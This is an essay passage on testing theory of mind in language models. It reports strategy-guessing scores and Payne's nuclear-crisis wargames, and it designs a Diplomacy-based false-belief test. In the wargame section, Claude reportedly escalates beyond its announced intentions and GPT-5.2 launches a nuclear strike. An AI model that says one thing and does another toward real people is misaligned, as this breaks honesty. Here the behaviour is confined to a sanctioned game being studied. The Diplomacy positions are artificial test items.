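| Strategies | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player favours Rock, the other always plays Paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
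| Each player mixes moves in fixed proportions | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One player reacts to the other's moves | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

Guessing would be right about once in 361 tries, or 0.3% of the time. The models therefore did effectively no better than chance when one player was responding to the other, which is the case most like a negotiation.

The lower scores don't necessarily reflect poor reasoning. The models could look back at no more than 50 rounds, and some strategies on the list were very similar. One plays Rock, Paper and Scissors 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, and another 50%, 33% and 17%. In 50 rounds, chance can easily produce a difference that large. Wang and Liu describe their measure as a practical proxy for theory of mind and don't claim the two are the same. The task requires recognising a pattern of behaviour, and the two programs being watched had no beliefs.

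In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested forecasts in a game closer to Diplomacy. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

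In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers this generally accurate. But a major conventional operation scores 80 and nuclear posturing scores 175, so a typical error could mean forecasting one instead of the other. GPT-5.2 also expected its rivals to be more restrained than they were, by 43 points on average.

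Deadlines led to much worse mistakes. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), Gemini confidently forecast that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, but it was about to lose. It chose a large nuclear campaign, which one of the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote that its rival's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

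Payne sees "rich theory of mind" in the models' private reasoning, and some of their descriptions of each other were perceptive. Their forecasts are weaker evidence of it. A program that averaged GPT-5.2's past actions would also have predicted restraint and been wrong at the same moment. Someone reasoning about motives should have given more weight to what GPT-5.2 stood to lose when time ran out. Gemini mentioned the danger, but its forecast didn't reflect it.

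Payne also found cases of projection, in which a model assumed that its rival thought as it did. Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, attributed this to poor self-control. Payne argues that it was a deliberate strategy. If so, GPT-5.2 made a more sophisticated version of the mistake young children make about Sally, failing to separate another mind from its own.

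### A test inside Diplomacy

A good test would combine the strengths of these experiments. It would include a question about a belief that might be false, make the agent's own best move depend on the answer, and involve partners the agent hasn't met. Diplomacy suits this kind of test because players negotiate in private, so one player can easily miss news that others have.

In one possible position, the agent plays Austria and has a fleet in Albania. Italy owns Naples and Tunis and has one fleet, in the Tyrrhenian Sea, that can reach either. Turkey has a fleet in the Ionian Sea that can also reach either. Italy has acted on Austria's warnings throughout the game.

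1. Turkey tells Austria that its fleet will attack Naples.
2. Austria passes this on to Italy.
3. Turkey tells Austria that it has changed its mind and will attack Tunis.
4. In one version, Austria tells Italy about the change. In the other, it sends Italy an equally long message about Germany.

Turkey's plan corresponds to the marble, and Italy to Sally. If Italy hasn't heard about the change, it will guard Naples. The Turkish fleet will then take Tunis and leave the Ionian Sea empty, so Austria should move in. If Italy has heard, the Italian and Turkish fleets will block each other at Tunis, so the Turkish fleet will stay in the Ionian Sea and an Austrian attack there would fail. Austria should then keep its fleet in Albania and support its army in Greece.

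The table shows where different agents would expect Italy's fleet to go, and what they would do with Austria's.

| Agent | Italy hasn't heard | Italy has heard |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks beliefs | Naples; enter the Ionian Sea | Tunis; support Greece |
| Goes by the latest news, whoever received it | Tunis; support Greece | Tunis; support Greece |
| Recognises a false-belief story and names the first place | Naples; enter the Ionian Sea | Naples; enter the Ionian Sea |

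Each of the two pattern-matching agents is right half the time, so an agent should earn credit for a pair of positions only if it gets both versions right. The pattern-matchers would then score zero, and an agent that guessed at random would score about 25%. Over 100 pairs, random guessing would rarely score more than 34%.

The tester should ask for Italy's order, Italy's belief and Austria's own order in separate copies of the game, so that one answer doesn't influence another. An agent that names the right belief but sends its fleet the wrong way has the problem that Riemer and colleagues found in Llama-2. An agent that moves correctly but can't say what Italy believes may have solved the position another way, or may be bad at explaining its reasoning.

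Cicero would probably move correctly in both versions. It predicts Italy's moves from the conversation between Austria and Italy, so the news from Turkey wouldn't affect its prediction unless Austria had passed it on. A third version would show the limits of this method. Austria sends Italy only the message about Germany, but Turkey mentions to Austria that Russia has already told Italy about the change. An agent that tracks beliefs would now expect Italy to guard Tunis. Cicero would probably still expect Italy to guard Naples, because the only evidence of what Italy knows is in a conversation that Cicero ignores when it predicts Italy's moves.

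Several controls would help to rule out other explanations:

- New games. The tester should create positions that have never appeared online and vary the countries, the provinces and the order of events. Otherwise an agent could learn that the second place named is usually the right answer.
- New partners. Some Italian players should trust Austria, and others should assume that Austria is lying and guard the other centre. The agent should start with no information about them and adjust after a few turns. The tester should also include an Italy that always guards Naples, to check whether the agent can tell a habit from a belief.
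- Reworded messages. The agent's answers should stay the same when the tester paraphrases the warning, abbreviates the provinces or adds irrelevant chat. They should change when a small edit changes what Italy knows, for example if Turkey announces its new plan to everyone.
- A search for shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might give the right answers, then tested each rule on new questions. They treated a rule as a likely shortcut if it scored at least 20 percentage points above guessing. The tester should do the same before using any position, and replace the ones that such a rule can solve.
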